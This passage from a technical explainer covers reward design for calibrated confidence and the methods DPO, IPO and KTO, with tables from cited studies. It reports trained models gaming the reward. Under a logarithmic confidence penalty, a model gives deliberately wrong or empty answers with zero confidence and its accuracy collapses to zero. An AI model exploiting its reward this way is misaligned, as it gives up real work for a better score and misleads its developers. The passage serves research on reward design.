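| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65 per cent chance of success. Raising λ to 5 lowers that threshold to about 2 per cent, but no value of λ removes it. If q were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, λ = 4.6 would be enough to remove it, because the difference in penalties could never exceed log 99, or 4.6.

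A bounded penalty can also make it advantageous to give a wrong answer if the penalty is too large relative to the correctness reward, as the doubled Brier column shows. Standardising the two parts separately could cause this by accident. If every response in a group states a confidence of 0.6, the Brier penalty is 0.16 for correct answers and 0.36 for wrong ones. The penalty's standard deviation is a fifth of the correctness reward's, so separate standardisation would multiply its relative weight by five, equivalent to λ = 0.2, well below the required 1. Damani and colleagues trained with a version of GRPO that adds the parts first and does not divide by the standard deviation.

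Even at λ = 1, the incentive to attempt hard questions is weak, because raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, notes that the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one, since both are 0 when q = 0. It tests a penalty weight of 1/3, which puts correct answers between 0.67 and 1 and wrong ones between −0.33 and 0.

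Damani and colleagues tested the two penalties on a task designed to be uncertain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier penalty, it predicted correctly 34.4 per cent of the time. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 per cent and its calibration was perfect.

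The same collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| With the logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 |

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. On HotpotQA, the model would have had to discover that deliberately wrong answers increase its reward, whereas the prediction task explicitly offered an invalid answer.

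Damani and colleagues also continued training a model that had already been trained for correctness, using the Brier penalty alone, which amounts to λ = 0. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the penalty only to the part of the response that discusses and states confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent and calibration error was 0.08.

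## Preference optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It computes its scores from the policy's own probabilities, so there is no output head to bound. A developer who wants to limit these implicit scores has to change the loss or the labels. Some of these changes limit how far the policy can move, while others limit only the influence of individual examples.

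### The score inside the policy

Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy for a score r is π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the margin. Any policy π therefore has an implicit score of β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a pair:

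L = −log σ(βh)

where h is the log-ratio margin, log(π/π₀) for the preferred response minus log(π/π₀) for the rejected one. If training makes the preferred response 10 times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, h is 4.6. At β = 0.1, the implicit margin is then 0.46 and the predicted preference is 0.61.

Implicit scores are bounded above but not below. A probability can't exceed 1, so no response can score above −β log π₀(y|x). If a response has a starting log-probability of −200 and β = 0.1, its maximum score is 20. The score of a rejected response can fall without limit as its probability approaches zero.

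The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so log ratios of −5 for the preferred response and −30 for the rejected one give the same loss as 15 and −10. In the first case, training has made the policy less likely to write either response, and the lost probability has moved to responses that no labeler compared. *C2-DPO* (2025) examines this problem.

DPO appeared in May 2023, but developers did not find suitable data and settings for it until about that autumn. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert credits models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 with opening up research on DPO.

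### Why β stops mattering

If every label for a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, for the same reason that linear scores keep growing. The optimum is an infinite h, at which the policy never produces the rejected response. The coefficient β is meant to keep the policy near its starting model, but it only multiplies h, so the optimum is the same for every positive β.

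Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples often produce one-sided labels even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, three labelers will all choose A about half the time. The best h is then infinite, whereas the true 80 per cent preference would make it (log 4)/β, or about 14 at β = 0.1.

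RLHF with a separate reward model has the same optimum as DPO if the reward model fits the labels completely. In practice it doesn't, because developers regularise the reward model or stop training it early. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

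### Maximising the preference probability itself

Their analysis puts both methods into one objective. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and μ for the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The policy π maximises the average of

Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from μ, Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ is the KL coefficient, written β elsewhere. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). This is the logit function that Llama 2's developers applied to their scores. It has no limits, so it keeps rewarding gains in preferences that are already close to 1.

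Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace it with Ψ(p) = p and call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). Each response's reward is its average probability of beating a response from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy can therefore change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ).

The simplest case has two responses that the starting model and μ both produce half the time, and everyone prefers the first. Against a random draw from μ, the first response meets itself half the time, which counts as a probability of 1/2, and otherwise wins. Its reward is 3/4, and the second response's reward is 1/4. The optimal log-ratio margin is the difference divided by τ:

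h = (3/4 − 1/4)/τ = 1/(2τ)

The policy generates the first response with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability is 1 at all three values of τ.

If a share p of people prefer the first response, the IPO margin becomes (2p − 1)/(2τ). The next table compares it with the DPO margin, log(p/(1 − p))/β, which *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives for mixed labels. The third column applies label smoothing with ε = 0.1 to DPO. Both τ and β are 0.1 throughout.

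| Share preferring the first response | Best h, DPO | Best h, label-smoothed DPO | Best h, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 21 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 22 | 5.0 |

IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each labelled pair, it minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

The proof that this loss matches the objective assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ. Datasets that pair a strong model's response with a weak model's don't meet this condition. With such data, the loss still sets a finite target but no longer optimises the stated objective exactly.

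IPO's target is finite but can still be very large. At τ = 0.01, the target is 50, and a policy that reaches it has changed the odds by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. IPO makes the coefficient τ effective, but the developer still has to choose a large enough τ.

In one of the small experiments, the policy chose among three responses, and the data contained one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top response for every τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform starting policy as τ increased. At τ = 1, the exact IPO solution gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

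Another example, with four responses whose preferences include a cycle, is less convincing. One response beats a rival 99 per cent of the time but loses to the other two 75 per cent of the time, while a second beats all three of its rivals 75 per cent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 DPO favours the first and IPO the second, and they attribute this to the extreme 99 per cent preference. But when every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores always rank responses by their average win rate, so DPO would also favour the second. The reported difference probably comes from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

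Preference As Reward, from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, maximises a sampled version of the IPO objective, with the starting model as μ and a reward model's predictions in place of human judgments. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had mentioned this approach but set it aside because reinforcement learning is resource-intensive. Preference As Reward relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which IPO avoids. At the coefficient of 0.005 used in the UltraFeedback experiment, the bound on the optimal policy is a factor of exp(200), which is far too loose to explain why the method worked there.

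### Which examples stop mattering

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, put the bound in a different place. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It borrows from prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it. For a desirable response, training maximises

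λ σ(u), where u = β( log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − z₀ )

and for an undesirable one it maximises λ σ(−u). The weight λ can differ between the two kinds of response. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, which the software calculates from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch. No gradient passes through z₀.

The table below shows how strongly one example pushes the policy under each loss. For the three pairwise methods, m is the implicit margin, which is h multiplied by β or τ. For KTO, m is u for a desirable response, with λ = 1. A negative m means that the policy conflicts with the label, and a negative push moves the policy against the label. The columns use different units, so only values within a column are comparable.

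| m | DPO | Label-smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 13 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −3 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.10 | −11 | 0.002 |

DPO learns little from pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With label smoothing, training increases the margin only up to 2.2 and pulls larger margins back, and IPO does the same at 0.5. KTO learns almost nothing from examples whose implicit reward is very high or very low.

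The top row matters most when labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels, and it warns that DPO gives the most weight to pairs that it ranks against their labels. Label smoothing barely reduces that weight, and under IPO the weight keeps growing as the disagreement grows. Only KTO gives such examples less weight, but it can't tell a mislabelled response from one that's correctly labelled but hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause underfitting, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

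KTO's bound doesn't give the policy a finite target. If 60 per cent of labels call a response desirable and 40 per cent undesirable, its average value with λ = 1 is

0.6 σ(u) + 0.4 σ(−u) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(u)

This always rises with u, so if z₀ is fixed, training increases u without limit, as it would if every label were positive. DPO has an unbounded loss and would stop at an implicit margin of 0.41 for a pair with the same split. Bounding each example's value therefore turns a narrow majority into a one-sided preference, whereas IPO has the opposite effect.

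Ethayarajh and colleagues count it as an advantage that KTO favours the majority's preference. Suppose the starting model is 100 times as likely to write the response the minority prefers as the one the majority prefers. At β = 0.1, a 60 per cent majority lets DPO shift the odds towards the majority's choice by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the minority's choice stays ahead. KTO would keep raising the odds of the majority's choice. However, the KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point when the evidence for a change is weak, as it does here under DPO.

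To test the shape of the value function, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass through UltraFeedback. They measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5% | 43.2% |
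| KTO with a linear value | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The version with log σ, which has no lower limit, lost most of KTO's advantage over DPO, and the fully unbounded linear version did worst. These results favour a function that flattens at both ends. But the second benchmark was also sensitive to other settings, since halving the weight on desirable responses cut accuracy from 52.6 to 30.5 per cent with the function's shape unchanged.

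*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) finds that a DPO policy trained with label smoothing can fit the distribution of preferences accurately and still put its highest probability on low-reward responses.

### The case for plain DPO

The zero-probability result describes what happens if training continues indefinitely. The experiments supporting it came close to that limit by updating a three-parameter policy 18,000 times. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam could move each parameter by roughly 180, far more than needed to make a probability effectively zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work and noted that early stopping can limit overfitting in DPO.

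Language models usually train on each pair only a few times, so Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and related losses over a limited number of updates instead of assuming convergence. In the four-model comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, DPO used at most a fifth of one pass through the data, so it trained on each pair at most once, yet it finished ahead of A2C and GRPO on two of the models.

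A large finite margin can come from small changes in the log-probability of each token. An implicit margin of 2 at β = 0.1 means h = 20, which changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 5 × 10⁸. If each response has 200 tokens, an average change of 0.05 per token is enough, because the changes add up over the 400 tokens. The policy may still behave much as before on most prompts. For short training runs, then, the infinite optimum is a weak reason to avoid DPO. It matters more when developers make many passes through a small dataset.

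### Implicit scores against a separate head

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model that ranks responses by its implicit scores. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these implicit reward models with ordinary ones that have a linear head. They trained both kinds from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and Bradley-Terry loss. They then tested them on data similar to the training data, on responses with a similar meaning but different tokens, and on other subjects.

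| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, linear head | Accuracy, implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

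Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two scores change in training. If only the reward model's head is trained, an update raises the score of any new response whose hidden state resembles the preferred response's more than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so paraphrases of the preferred response tend to score higher too. An implicit score instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "yes" more likely at some position takes probability away from alternatives such as "sure", so training on one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

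The effect was most extreme in a small experiment that trained the models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, the linear-head models were right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time because they almost always ranked the paraphrases in reverse.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they also have to learn to write good responses. They used the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the linear-head model, but it didn't generate a single correct route. This can happen because a correct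 response can double in probability, which raises its implicit score, and still be too unlikely to be generated.

The gap depends on whether the score comes from a representation of the response or from the probabilities of its tokens. The evidence doesn't suggest that the lack of a bound causes the gap. Linear heads are unbounded too, and Razin and colleagues reach the same main conclusions when they replace the linear head with the probability of a "Yes" token, which lies between 0 and 1.

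Using one network as both policy and reward model creates a further problem when the policy can't represent every possible set of scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, of which the second is the best and the third the worst. The policy has a single parameter and can raise the first response's score only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third, DPO raises the first's score to fit them, and so ranks it above the second. Bounding the scores wouldn't restore the right order.

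### Putting limits on implicit scores

An implicit score can be trained to match a bounded one. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) uses squared error to train the policy to match the score differences of a separate reward model. If that reward model's scores lie in an interval of width B, no target for h exceeds B/β. The method needs the separate reward model that DPO was meant to avoid, but it still avoids reinforcement learning.

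*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from graded utilities instead, and proves that differences in implicit score equal differences in utility at the minimum of the DPO loss. Utilities between 0 and 1 would keep every implicit margin within 1, and h within 10 at β = 0.1. This result holds only if the labels favour the better response exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the utilities, because the margin is infinite again if they always favour it.

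*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which trains image generators on groups of ranked outputs, derives a limit on the whole policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Its loss gives each output in a group a finite best implicit score, positive for the better ones and negative for the worse. If the implicit scores of all possible outputs lie within a range Δ, the divergence is at most Δ/η, where η corresponds to β. This is the same limit as B/β for a bounded explicit score. For implicit scores, it assumes that the trained model's log ratios match the best scores and that outputs outside the training groups also stay within the range. The loss doesn't enforce the second assumption.
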